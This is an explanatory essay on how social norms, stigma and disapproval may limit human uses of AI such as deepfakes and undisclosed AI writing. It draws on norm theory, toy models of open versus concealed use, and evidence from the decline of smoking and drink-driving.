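# Social stigma and informal norms as a brake on the spread of AI uses

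## What are stigma and informal norms?

A person who would be ashamed if the office found out may never make a sexual deepfake of a colleague, meaning an AI-made image or video that puts a real person into a sexual scene that never took place. The same person may instead make one at home and show it to nobody. Worry about what colleagues would think affects behavior in both cases, but it prevents the deepfake from being made only in the first.

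Social scientists have studied this kind of pressure mainly through the ideas of social norms and stigma. A social norm is a rule that people follow because they expect others in their circle to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. Stigma is a mark of disgrace that lowers a person's standing because of something they do or are. Neither depends on laws or technical restrictions. Both already affect some uses of AI, but it is hard to establish how much they can limit them, partly because the number of people who do something is easily confused with the number who are seen doing it.

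### Social norms

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), defines a social norm by people's expectations rather than their behavior. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever their neighbors did, so tooth-brushing is a shared habit, not a social norm. Norms in Bicchieri's sense are public and shared, as laws are, but no authority backs them, and often nobody enforces them. When people do enforce them, they use informal sanctions, which are penalties imposed without official power, ranging from gossip and open censure to ostracism.

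The book's first chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, defines a social norm as a rule that enough people in a population know exists and applies to a certain kind of situation, and prefer to follow there on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people will conform only if they also believe that breaking the rule may bring punishment.

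An office employee may believe that hardly anyone makes sexual pictures of colleagues and that nearly everyone would condemn it. One belief can change without the other. An employee who learns that half the department swaps such pictures in a private chat still knows what colleagues say in public, but no longer expects them to act on it. If the employee refrained only because of the norm, that reason is gone. An employee who thinks the act is wrong whatever others do would still refuse, and Bicchieri uses this difference to separate moral rules from social norms.

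The conditions matter most when people would gain by breaking the rule. Bicchieri illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A player who cares only about the money defects, because defecting brings 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. A player who follows a norm of cooperation most prefers mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then cheating a cooperator, and last being cheated. Such a player does whatever they expect the other to do. Two freelance writers who have each promised a client to work without AI are in roughly this position. Each would gain by being the only one to break the promise, and a writer who keeps it only because the other does will break it if they come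 to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the other has.

People sometimes misjudge what others think. Bicchieri cites interviews from the early 1970s in which every landlord asked in Oregon was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the same landlords guessed that only half of the others would be. Social psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most people privately hold one view but wrongly believe that most others hold another. It can keep a norm in place for a long time even though most people dislike it.

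Much AI use is private, which makes norms against it harder to enforce. Some people comply with a norm because they accept that others are entitled to expect it of them. Others comply only because they fear punishment, and they have nothing to fear if they can hide the act. A rule can therefore have public support while many people secretly break it. Bicchieri hypothesizes that norms about private behavior may last longer than others because nobody sees who complies, but may then decay very quickly once people learn how common violations are.

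A norm also holds within a particular group, so one group may forbid what a neighboring group allows. The group that matters to a person is their reference group, the people whose opinions they care about when deciding what to do.

### Stigma

Stigma differs from a norm in that it attaches to a person rather than an act. The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Stigma* (1963), described it as a deeply discrediting attribute that reduces its bearer in the minds of others "from a whole and usual person to a tainted, discounted one". He qualified this by noting that the same attribute can disgrace one person and be ordinary in another. His example is a professional criminal who looked over his shoulder before entering a public library, in case anyone who knew him was watching. Using a library was shameful among the criminal's peers, but would not have embarrassed a middle-class boy.

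Goffman called a person *discredited* when others already know of the stigma or can see it at once, and *discreditable* when they do not know yet. An employee whose AI-written report passed as their own work is discreditable, and so is someone who secretly made a deepfake. Both have a strong interest in controlling what others find out. Goffman also described people whom disgrace hardly affects, because they stand apart from those who judge them and consider themselves normal. A man whose friends all find his deepfake funny is close to that position, and his colleagues' disgust may have little effect on him.

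Link and Phelan (2001), in *Conceptualizing Stigma*, define stigma as a set of components that occur together. People label a difference, tie the label to a negative stereotype, and set the labeled people apart as "them". The labeled people then lose status and suffer discrimination. All of this requires power. Employees may despise a director who signs AI-written letters, and the director may lose nothing, but an editor who despises a freelancer for the same reason can stop commissioning work.

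In a 1987 experiment, Link and colleagues had respondents read a description of a person randomly labeled as either a former mental patient or a former back-pain patient. They also measured how dangerous each respondent thought mental patients were in general. This belief strongly predicted rejection of the person labeled a former mental patient but did not affect reactions to the person labeled a former back-pain patient. A label such as "AI-written" could similarly turn readers against a writer if they already think people who use AI are lazy, and have little effect on other readers.

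Link and Phelan prefer the word "label" to "mark" because people attach labels to others, rightly or wrongly. They mention women who were labeled witches.

### Law, price, design and disapproval

Disapproval is one of several forces that act on a person at once. In *Code v2* (2006), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig identified four: law, social norms, the market and architecture, by which he meant the way the physical world or a piece of software is built. His example was smoking. Law forbids selling cigarettes to minors. Norms require a smoker to ask before lighting up in someone else's car, but not at a picnic. The market sets a price. Architecture includes the design of the cigarette, since a strong smell limits where it can be smoked and added nicotine makes it harder to give up. The regulation a smoker faces is the sum of the four, so a change in any of them changes the total.

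The same scheme applies to deepfakes. A criminal penalty is law, the software's subscription fee is the market, an image generator that blocks requests to undress someone in a photograph is architecture, and the shame of being found out is the norm. A free program that makes a convincing fake in a minute removes most of the constraint from price and design, so the remaining constraint comes mainly from law and norms.

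Lessig's *The Law of the Horse* (1999) notes that norms, like law, punish after the event, but that a community does the punishing instead of a government. Klonick's *Re-Shaming the Debate* (2016) defines a social norm as a rule with no official source and no official sanction, which means that no court hears the accused and no investigator establishes the facts. As a result, according to the legal scholar Eric Posner's *A Terrible Shame* (2015), people shame others who did nothing wrong, overlook some who did, and punish with little regard to how serious the offense was.

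Klonick opens with a case of online shaming that harmed people on both sides. At a conference for programmers, a woman overheard two men sharing a sexual joke and tweeted their photograph. One of the men lost his job. Anonymous users then sent the woman threats of rape and death, and attackers crippled her employer's website and demanded her dismissal. The company fired her the next day.

However, disapproval is quick and inexpensive. Posner concedes that courts are slow, lawyers are expensive and standards of proof are high, and that people who shame an offender need not wait for a legislature to act. He still thinks the trade-off is a bad one, since in his view the most consistent targets of shaming on social media have been women who voice opinions or leave boyfriends. His criticism and Klonick's apply most clearly to crowds of strangers. Colleagues in one office, or members of one profession,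 often know the facts and the person, and can express mild disapproval where a crowd would demand a dismissal. They can also be wrong, though, and nobody reviews their judgment.

Norms also constrain people in far more contexts of life than law does, according to Lessig's *The Constitution of Code*. A police officer is rarely present when someone opens a laptop at home, but that person may well think of what a sister or a friend would say. For people who accept the norm as fair, that thought can be enough to restrain them even when there is no chance of discovery.

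### What disapproval can do to a practice

Disapproval of a practice can have several outcomes. *Deterrence* means people give up the practice or never start. *Concealment* means they continue but hide it. *Displacement* means the practice moves to groups, places or firms where nobody minds. *Normalization* means the disapproval fades as the practice becomes common or accepted.

Displacement need not break any rule. Bicchieri retells the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who felt bound to repay any favor and so tried not to receive one. They mended leaking roofs at night, before a neighbor could offer to help. An author who submits only to journals that never ask about AI similarly avoids having to answer the question.

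These outcomes are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose 40 writers at a firm use AI for their drafts, 30 of them openly, and a year after an angry staff meeting only 9 do so openly. Perhaps 28 writers stopped using AI, and 9 of the remaining 12 are still open about it. Perhaps all 40 still use it and 31 now hide it. Or perhaps 28 moved to firms that don't object and kept using AI there. The visible count at the original firm is 9 in each case, but the number of these writers who use AI is 12 in the case of deterrence and 40 in the other two. Normalization usually makes a practice more visible, but it can also lower a count based on complaints, because colleagues stop remarking on what everybody does. The outcomes can also mix, with some writers giving up AI and others hiding their use.

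Bicchieri points out that if a norm forbids something and nobody is seen doing it, one cannot tell whether the norm is the reason without finding out what people believe and expect.

The word "delve" is a small example. In early 2024, researchers noticed that ChatGPT overused it and a few other words, such as "intricate". Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked these words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million scientific papers and found that their use began to decline in April 2024, just after the publicity. They concluded that the words had acquired a bad reputation and that authors who still used AI were removing them. They argued that a newer model could not easily explain the timing, since OpenAI did not release GPT-4o until May.

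In *How Did Writing Change At CHI*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) tracked the same words through the full texts of papers from a large conference on human-computer interaction. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. They doubt that authors were avoiding signs of AI use, because only some of the telltale words declined, and they think it more plausible that newer models had stopped producing those words. The selective decline is weaker evidence than it seems, since authors hiding their use of AI would remove only the words they knew to be giveaways. But "underscore", also a known giveaway, kept rising, to 1.23 in 2026, which favors the explanation that the models changed. Neither study counted the people who used AI. Under either explanation, "delve" became rarer while people kept using AI, so judging by that word alone would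 wrongly suggest that the practice was dying out.

### The AI uses at issue

Undisclosed AI writing is the most common of the contested uses. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 200 articles from different American newspapers, all flagged as involving AI, and found that 96.5% of the authors and 94.0% of the publishers did not disclose AI use. Journalists may have been concealing it or may have thought it too trivial to mention, so these figures alone cannot establish that anyone was ashamed.

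Unlike undisclosed AI writing, deepfakes of real people's images and voices have an identifiable victim. But both cause aggregate harm, meaning harm that grows with the number of people who take part, so a norm that most people obey can do a lot of good. Other uses could cause single-actor harm, where one person or firm is enough to do great damage, for example by using AI to help make and release a dangerous pathogen. A norm against such a use may fail even if it deters 999 people in 1,000.

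People may also disapprove of AI uses that hurt nobody. A researcher writing in a second language may ask a chatbot to correct the grammar, and a patient who can no longer speak may use a synthetic copy of their own voice. Bicchieri warns that many norms do no social good and are hard to remove once established. Concern about social pressure is old, and Lessig reads John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) as a defense against stigma and intolerance as much as against the state. Kosch and colleagues note that automatic detectors of AI writing give false positives on non-dominant varieties of a language, so writers whose English departs from the standard can be wrongly labeled as AI users.

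## How does disapproval change what people do?

Economists often treat disapproval as a penalty that people weigh against what they gain from an act. This leaves out a lot, but it lets us calculate with simple arithmetic how many people a norm deters and how many it leads to act in secret.

### Using a tool openly or in secret

Suppose that everyone in a large firm could use an AI tool that their colleagues disapprove of. Each person's benefit from using it, *b*, is spread evenly across the staff from 0 to 10, so a tenth of them gain between 0 and 1, another tenth between 1 and 2, and so on. Anyone who uses the tool openly loses *s* to disapproval, measured on the same scale, and a person uses it if *b* is greater than *s*. All the numbers in this example are invented. If *s* is 6, 40% of the staff use the tool and disapproval deters the other 60%. Because the users are open about it, anyone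 could count them by looking around the office.

Now suppose people can hide their use. Hiding takes some effort, *c*, such as rewriting the tool's phrases or working on a private laptop. Colleagues find out with probability *p*, and the user then faces a penalty *S*, which is probably larger than *s* because the user has deceived people as well as used the tool. The expected burden of secret use is *c* + *pS*. If *c* is 0.4, *p* is 0.2 and *S* is 8, this is 0.4 + 1.6 = 2. The burden of open use is 6, so every user hides, and everyone whose benefit exceeds 2 now uses the tool. That is 80% of the staff, twice as many as before. Colleagues discover a fifth of these users, or 16% of the staff.

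If disapproval in the firm grows and *S* doubles to 16, the cost of secret use rises to 3.6, and 64% still use the tool. Doubling the chance of discovery to 0.4 while *S* stays at 8 has the same effect on use, because the model multiplies *S* by that chance.

| Situation | Cheapest way to use the tool costs | Staff who use it | Staff known to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can hide, *s* = 6 | 6 | 40% | 40% |
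| Hiding possible, *p* = 0.2, *S* = 8 | 2 | 80% | 16% |
| Penalty doubles, *S* = 16 | 3.6 | 64% | 13% |
| Chance of discovery doubles, *p* = 0.4 | 3.6 | 64% | 26% |

How easily colleagues can detect a practice therefore matters as much as how strongly they disapprove of it. The last two rows have the same number of users, but the final row has twice as many known users. A firm that improved its detection would see known use rise from 16% to 26% while actual use fell from 80% to 64%, and might wrongly conclude that its policy had failed. Dividing known use by *p* would give actual use, but *p* is hard to estimate because successful hiding leaves no trace.

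In the model, once open use is more burdensome than secret use, making open use even more burdensome deters nobody else. If *s* rises from 1 to 3 while the burden of secret use stays at 2, open use falls from 90% of staff to zero, but total use falls only to 80%. To bring total use back to the original 40%, colleagues would have to make hiding as burdensome as open use, which would take a 70% chance of discovery or a penalty of 28.

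The chance of discovery, *p*, also depends on the norm. Acemoglu and Jackson make this point about law-breaking in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, since the authorities rely partly on private cooperation and whistle-blowing to detect it. The same should be true in an office, where colleagues who no longer mind a practice stop mentioning it to the boss, so *p* falls along with *S*. If *p* in the example dropped to 0.1, the cost of secret use would be 1.2 and 88% would use the tool, even if the boss were just as angry about it as before.

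Everyone hides in this example because everyone faces the same disapproval. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, vary the disapproval in a model of a platform that requires creators to label AI-made content. Audiences value labeled content at only a fraction of its quality, which differs from creator to creator. Creators who leave off the label avoid this discount unless the platform's imperfect detector catches them, in which case they face the discount, a further loss of trust and a penalty. Creators avoid AI if their audiences object to it strongly, disclose it if their audiences hardly mind, and may conceal it if their audiences fall in between. The first group avoids even secret use because a creator who gets caught loses nearly everything the work would have earned.

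In the model, creators' behavior changes as AI content becomes more valuable. At first, they either avoid AI or disclose it, because the platform sets a penalty high enough to prevent concealment. Then some start concealing it. Finally, all creators use AI and differ only in whether they disclose it, and the platform's most profitable penalty is zero. The model assumes a platform that cares about revenue, and a profession that cares about its reputation might keep its penalties.

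The benefit *b* is not fixed either. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues ran experiments with about 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, measuring what they would pay for a three-month subscription to a leading AI service for their teenager. Parents were willing to pay much more when they believed that more other teenagers used AI. According to the working paper on the research, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), information about possible harms made parents more supportive of banning AI in schools but did not reduce their own demand for it. Learning about other families' use barely changed parents' opinion of AI's quality, so fear of being left behind seems a better explanation than learning from others, and parents with that fear can sincerely disapprove of a practice and still pay for it.

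### What observers infer about a person

So far the social penalty has been a number picked in advance. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, derive it from what observers conclude about a person. In their theory, people differ in how much they care about doing right, and others can only guess this from their behavior. The pressure to behave well is the gap between observers' average opinion of people who behave well and their average opinion of people who don't, multiplied by how much people care about their reputation.

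Suppose *v* measures, from 0 to 1, how much a person minds doing some disapproved thing, and the density of people at each value of *v* is 2*v*. Scrupulous people are then more common than unscrupulous ones, with 1% of people below 0.1 and 19% above 0.9. If everyone below some threshold *t* does the thing and everyone above it abstains, the share who do it is *t*². Their average *v* is 2*t*/3, and the abstainers' average is higher by (2/3)/(1 + *t*).

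At *t* = 0.1, 1% of people do it. Their average *v* is 0.07 and the abstainers' is 0.67, a gap of 0.61 when calculated from the unrounded averages. Observers can assume that anyone they catch is among the least scrupulous people around. At *t* = 0.9, 81% do it, the averages are 0.60 and 0.95, and the gap is 0.35, so doing it marks a person as ordinary. In this population, disapproval loses force as the practice spreads, which is one way a practice can become normal without anyone's values changing.

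The result changes with the distribution of *v*. If *v* is spread evenly, the gap is 0.5 however many people do the thing. If unscrupulous people are more common, with a density of 2(1 − *v*), the gap grows as the practice spreads, from 0.35 when 19% do it to 0.61 when 99% do. At that point hardly anyone looks bad for joining in, but the few who refuse look admirable. *Laws and Norms* (2025), by the same two economists, treats a single-peaked distribution as the most natural case. Under that distribution, the pressure is strongest when nearly everyone or nearly no one complies, and weakest in between, when both choices are common and observers learn little from either. A profession in which about half the members use AI may be in that middle range, but that depends on how scruples are distributed among its members.

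When pressure weakens as a practice spreads, the same population can settle into different norms. Take the density 2*v* again, and suppose the practice gives everyone a benefit of 1.9 and causes each person discomfort equal to their own *v*. Suppose also that people weigh the gap in reputation between those who do it and those who don't three times as heavily as discomfort. If nobody does it, observers will assume that the first person to try has no scruples at all. The gap is then 0.67 and the penalty is 2, which exceeds the benefit, so nobody starts. If 59% do it, the gap is 0.38 and the penalty is about 1.13. The benefit exceeds the penalty by 0.77, so everyone with a *v* below 0.77 does it, and they make up 59% of the population. Either state can last indefinitely. The boundary between them is at about 1.7% use. If slightly more people than that take up the practice, each newcomer makes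 it a little less shameful for the next, until use reaches 59%.

When people hide what they do, a clean reputation becomes less informative. Suppose that 81% of people adopt a stigmatized use of AI and four in five of them escape notice. Most people with a clean reputation are then secret users, and the average *v* among people with a clean reputation is 0.68, against 0.60 among those who were caught. Hiding has shrunk the gap from 0.35 to 0.08, so getting caught causes little embarrassment beyond that of having lied. But this holds only if observers realize how common secret use is. If they believe that almost nobody does it, they will keep treating the few they catch as disgraceful.

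Bénabou and Tirole cite a study by Patricia Funk of the introduction of postal voting in Switzerland, which made it easier to vote but harder for neighbors to see who had voted. Turnout did not rise overall, and it fell in small communities. The reform changed both convenience and visibility, so the study cannot isolate the effect of visibility, but it is hard to explain why turnout would fall after voting became easier if visibility did not matter.

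Publicity also has limits, because when people differ in how much they care about their image, observers begin to suspect that good conduct is for show. In the 2006 model, once publicity is high, its total effect grows only with the cube root of the amount of publicity, so doubling the effect takes eight times as much. Writers who advertise that they never use AI may face the same suspicion.

A weakened norm can also take a long time to recover. Bénabou and Tirole describe a study by Besley, Jensen and Persson of local taxes in Britain, which about 97% of people originally paid. An unpopular poll tax replaced the property-based tax from 1990 to 1993, and evasion rose to about 15%. In 2009 evasion was still higher than before the poll tax, and compliance remained lowest in the councils with the strongest initial backlash. If norms about AI work like this, a short period of widespread rule-breaking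 could weaken them for years.

### Tipping points and cascades

Small differences between groups can produce large differences in what they do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagines 100 people in a square where a riot may start. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins, and the riot ends with one rioter. Newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the crowds differ by one person. Granovetter concludes that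 it is risky to infer what individuals are like from what their group does.

The same process could occur in an office where each person will admit to using AI once enough others have. But people can respond only to what they see. If the person with a threshold of 0 uses AI in secret, the next person sees nobody using it and stays quiet. Concealment can therefore delay normalization, and a practice may remain shameful in public long after most people have taken it up.

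In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested how large a minority must be to overturn an established habit. They recruited 194 people online and put them in 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired people at random and showed both the same picture of a face. The two earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money otherwise. Each group quickly agreed on a name. The researchers then added confederates, who made up 15% to 35% of a group and kept pushing a different name.

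In groups where confederates made up less than 25%, on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In every group where confederates made up 25% or more, a majority of the other participants adopted it. Where confederates made up 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the others did. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

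Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% figure to hold everywhere, and their experiment differs from a dispute about AI. Nobody in it cared which name won, and everyone gained by matching their partner. In a dispute about AI, someone who finds AI-written condolence letters insulting has a reason to hold out even when everyone else has given in, and someone who saves two hours a day with AI benefits whether or not anyone agrees. The minority needed to be only slightly larger when the researchers gave people a bias toward the old convention, but that result comes from a simulation. Confederates also have to be visible, so people who use AI secretly cannot form this kind of committed minority.

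Disapproval can spread in the same way as a practice. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguish two processes. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger adopt the belief that others seem to hold. In a reputational cascade, people join in because they want approval or fear censure, whatever they privately think. In their example of a waste spill, a few journalists and politicians attack the company responsible, others join the attack to look virtuous, and as the criticism grows, still more people learn what they are expected to say. The two kinds of cascade usually reinforce each other.

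The two cascades ought to produce different private behavior. A parent who believes that AI companions harm teenagers will probably keep their own child away from them, while one who repeats that opinion only to fit in may condemn the companions at a school meeting and install one at home. A reputational cascade requires many people whose public and private positions differ, and these people are the most likely to hide what they do. But according to Kuran and Sunstein, people who never hear a doubt expressed may eventually stop having it, so those who first repeated an opinion to fit in can come to believe it.

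### Mistaken beliefs about what others think

People respond to the disapproval they expect, and their expectations can be wrong. The Oregon landlords who misjudged one another were a case of pluralistic ignorance, and *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) reviews many more. In one of the earliest studies, the psychologist Daniel Katz surveyed American college students. Most white fraternity members said privately that they had no objection to admitting members of racial minorities, but they consistently voted against admitting them because they believed that most of their fellow members objected. A change in private attitudes therefore doesn't change a norm unless people also notice that others have changed.

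People misjudge their group's views partly because its loudest members are often its least typical. Prison guards with hard-line views tended to appoint themselves spokesmen, so other guards overestimated how harsh their colleagues were. In a vegetarian student dormitory, one conspicuous and very strict vegan contributed to a similar mistake. Two outspoken opponents of AI in a newsroom could likewise lead their colleagues to overestimate opposition to it.

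In the firm described above, suppose colleagues' disapproval would cost an open user only 1, but everyone believes it would cost 6, and hiding costs 2. Then 80% use the tool in secret, though only 16% are known to use it. If everyone learned the true cost from an anonymous survey, users would have no reason to hide, and the 90% whose benefit exceeds 1 would use the tool openly. Known use would rise from 16% to 90%, which an observer could easily mistake for a boom in use, but actual use would rise by only 10 percentage points.

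People can also overestimate how common a practice is. The Hechinger Report quotes a student who thinks that a small group of heavy AI users leads others to assume that most students use AI. Correcting such overestimates may strengthen the norm against the practice. Bénabou and Tirole cite work on American students who overestimated how much their peers approved of drinking. After researchers told students what their peers actually thought, the students reported drinking less.

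These corrections sometimes change consequential decisions. Saudi men greatly underestimated how many other men in their social network approved of wives working outside the home, and more of them allowed their own wives to do so once they learned the truth. But *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, a study of public engagement in climate action, notes that researchers know little about whether such misperceptions extend to consequential behavior or whether correcting them changes what people do. The drinking study is weaker evidence than the Saudi one because it relied on students' own reports, and students who had just learned that their peers disliked heavy drinking may have become less willing to admit to it.

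### What the models leave out

Granovetter says his models take people's preferences as given. But disapproval may work mainly by changing those preferences. If 30% of the staff in the example thought using the tool was wrong and would refuse it even in complete secrecy, secret use would fall from 80% to 56%, whatever the chance of discovery. The calculations above can't show how often a norm makes people think this way.

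People also answer to several audiences. Kuran and Sunstein point out that a person can say opposite things to different groups, as long as the groups stay apart. Some people treat general condemnation as a reward, especially if it brings them standing among fellow dissenters. For them *s* is negative, and louder condemnation makes open use more attractive. Others can move to a firm where nobody minds the tool. If the burden of moving is 1, everyone who gains more than 1 will move instead of hiding their use.

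Penalties also vary with power. A senior partner whom nobody dares to criticize may face an *S* of 1, which makes the burden of hiding AI use 0.6, while a trainee faces an *S* of 20 and a burden of 4.4. Even if both groups gained equally from the tool, nearly every senior partner would use it, but only 56% of trainees would.

The simple model also assumes that people who abstain are never penalized. In Wu and colleagues' model, creators can likewise clear themselves of a false accusation without any loss. But automatic detectors wrongly flag some human writing, and rumors are no more reliable. The risk of a false accusation gives people less reason to abstain. Suppose that colleagues wrongly accuse one abstainer in ten and impose the full penalty of 8. Abstaining now carries an expected penalty of 0.8, so the extra expected penalty for secret use falls from 2 to 1.2, and use rises from 80%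 to 88%.

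## Did disapproval make smoking and drink-driving rarer?

Smoking and drink-driving are probably the best evidence that disapproval can deter people. Both were ordinary in the 1960s, and both became shameful and much rarer over the next generation or two. But governments also taxed, restricted or prosecuted them over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from disapproval.

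### The decline of smoking

In the mid-1960s, 42% of American adults smoked. By 2025, 9% did, according to Stobbe (2026) in *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook*, which credits taxes, price rises, smoking bans, education campaigns and the falling social acceptability of smoking in public. In England, smoking fell from 24% in 2007, when a ban on smoking in enclosed public places and workplaces took effect, to 14% in 2018 (*Perceived non-smoking norms and motivation to stop smoking, quit attempts, and cessation*).

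These figures come from surveys, so ashamed smokers could have lied. *Youth Smoking, Cigarette Prices, and Anti-Smoking Sentiment* (DeCicca, Kenkel and colleagues, 2006) cites a 1994 review of studies that checked people's answers against chemical traces in their bodies. The review found that smokers were fairly accurate about whether they smoked but understated how much. Shame may have grown since then, but false answers could hardly account for a fall of 33 percentage points.

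In 1988, California voters approved a tax of 25 cents a pack on cigarettes and reserved a fifth of the revenue for reducing tobacco use. The resulting program aimed to make tobacco "less desirable, less acceptable, and less accessible", according to *A Special Role for Lawyers in a Social Norm Change Movement* (Graff and Ackerman, 2009). Public health researchers call this approach denormalization. The program's advertisements told everyone that secondhand smoke kills and that the tobacco industry lies, rather than urging individual smokers to quit. Before California banned smoking in bars in the late 1990s, the program ran advertisements in which bar workers described their experiences, according to UC San Diego.

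Adult smoking in California fell from 22.7% in 1988 to 14.0% in 2006, but the raw figures prove little, because the tax rose at the same time and Graff and Ackerman's organization gave the campaign legal help. *The Effect of the California Tobacco Control Program on Smoking Prevalence* (Lightwood and Glantz, 2013) compared California with 38 states that had no substantial program, allowing for differences in cigarette prices and incomes. Each extra dollar per resident in California's cumulative spending was associated with a smoking rate about 0.05 percentage points lower and with 1.4 fewer packs a year bought by each remaining smoker. Price alone therefore does not explain the fall. But the money supported new laws as well as advertising, so the estimate covers the whole program, not just disapproval.

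### Disapproval, taxes and bans

Other researchers have tried to measure disapproval directly. *Effect of increased social unacceptability of cigarette smoking* uses people's answers about where smoking should be allowed to build an index of how unacceptable they find it. The index and the price of cigarettes had independent effects of similar size on consumption. If the average American's views came to resemble Californians', consumption would fall by an estimated 15%, as much as it would after a $1.17 rise in the cigarette tax.

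DeCicca and colleagues combined nine survey questions into a measure of anti-smoking feeling in each state, and compared it with smoking among young people in 1992 and 2000. When they left this measure out of their analysis, a 10% higher price was associated with roughly 5% to 7.5% fewer young smokers. When they included it, the effect of price on whether young people smoked almost vanished. Their model predicted that replacing California's attitudes with Kentucky's would raise smoking by about 12 percentage points, in a group where 23% smoked.

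The likely explanation is that states that dislike smoking also tax it more. Anti-smoking feeling in 1992 predicted later tax increases, but taxes in 1992 did not predict later changes in feeling. Anti-smoking feeling might also be weaker in some states because more people there smoke, so DeCicca and colleagues recalculated their measure using only households where nobody had ever smoked, and the main results held. They still warn that they have not shown that anti-smoking feeling causes young people to avoid cigarettes, because states where it is strong may differ in other ways, such as running better tobacco programs.

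Price also affects smoking. *Can Cigarette Taxes Still Reduce Teen Smoking* describes later research in which higher taxes reduced youth smoking between 1991 and 2005, though by less than older studies had suggested. In lower-income countries, Kostova, Ross and colleagues found in *Prices and Cigarette Demand* that a 10% higher price reduced the share of young people who smoked by about 6%, even after allowing for local anti-smoking sentiment. Indoor smoking bans have less consistent effects. *Tobacco smoking*, a review of the evidence, reports that researchers could not detect an effect on smoking rates in France, but that a ban seemed to have one in England.

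Comparing individual smokers avoids some of the problems of comparing states. Schoenaker, Brennan and colleagues (2018), in *Anti-smoking social norms are associated with increased cessation behaviours*, interviewed 1,348 smokers in the Australian state of Victoria twice, about a week apart. The 31% who said at the first interview that they felt embarrassed to tell people they smoked had about twice the odds of trying to quit before the second, after adjustment for addiction, price rises, advertising and the introduction of plain packaging. Disapproval from friends and family was more weakly linked to quit attempts, and that link could have been due to chance. Only about 6% of the sample tried to quit that week, and too few succeeded to study lasting success. The researchers also cite a Mexican study in which smokers who felt increasingly marginalized were less likely to quit successfully.

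*Trends in Social Norms Towards Smoking Between 2002 and 2015* (East, Hitchman and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger survey, of 23,831 daily smokers in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Contrary to what the researchers expected, the share who agreed that society disapproves of smoking rose from 83% in 2002 to 87% in 2006–2007, then fell to 78% by 2013–2015. Smoking kept falling in all four countries. Smokers may have perceived less disapproval because those who have to go outside no longer smoke beside people who mind, and so hear fewer complaints.

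It is also possible that the smokers who cared most about disapproval had already quit. Scientific American's *Speakeasy Smoking?* describes research in Framingham, Massachusetts, that fits this explanation. Friends and relatives there tended to quit together, and the remaining smokers ended up in isolated pockets of the social network. In East and colleagues' survey, about 55% of daily smokers said that most of their five closest friends smoked, and this barely changed in over a decade. People whose reference group smokes may hear little criticism however strongly everyone else disapproves. How much disapproval remaining smokers feel is therefore a poor guide to how many people it has already deterred.

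### Drink-driving

Road deaths are a better measure of drink-driving than surveys, because coroners test the blood of dead drivers, while people can conceal their drinking in a survey. *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, drink-drive collisions* (2026) combines these tests with roadside breath tests. In 1979, 26% of road deaths occurred in collisions involving a driver over the legal limit. By 1989 the figure was 15%, and it has since stayed between 12% and 18%. Roads also became safer in general, but drink-drive collisions fell by 78% between 1979 and 2024, compared with 60% for reported collisions of all kinds.

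Attitudes changed as well. According to figures the Department for Transport released in 2014, more than half of male drivers in 1979 admitted to drink-driving every week. In the department's 2014 survey, 92% of people said they would feel ashamed if police caught them drink-driving. The two questions differ, so the figures can't show how much attitudes changed, but drink-driving had clearly become shameful.

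Britain introduced its first legal alcohol limit for drivers in the Road Safety Act 1967. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross, in *Law, Science, and Accidents* (1973), found that deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell by about two-thirds when the act took effect. The improvement faded within a few years. Ross argued that drivers had at first overestimated their chance of being tested. Fear of the police reduced drink-driving quickly, but disapproval was not yet strong enough to sustain the change.

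The lasting improvement came in the 1980s, when police began using breath readings as evidence (in 1983), governments ran repeated campaigns, and tolerance of drink-driving declined. Figures at five-year intervals cannot show which of these changes came first, and they may have reinforced one another. The criminologist Ross Homel, who studied random breath testing in Australia in the 1980s, argued that it gave drinkers an excuse to refuse another round, because they could blame the police rather than look timid in front of their friends.

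### Gentle nudges and hard shoves

Laws against widely accepted behavior depend on officials who may accept it themselves. In *Gentle Nudges vs. Hard Shoves* (2000), the legal scholar Dan Kahan calls this the problem of sticky norms. If a penalty is much harsher than people think the offense deserves, police officers look away, prosecutors drop charges and jurors acquit. The public then sees that officials do not take the offense seriously, which strengthens the old norm. If the penalty is only slightly harsher than people think is fair, most officials will enforce it. Regular enforcement makes the behavior look worse, and legislators can then raise the penalty.

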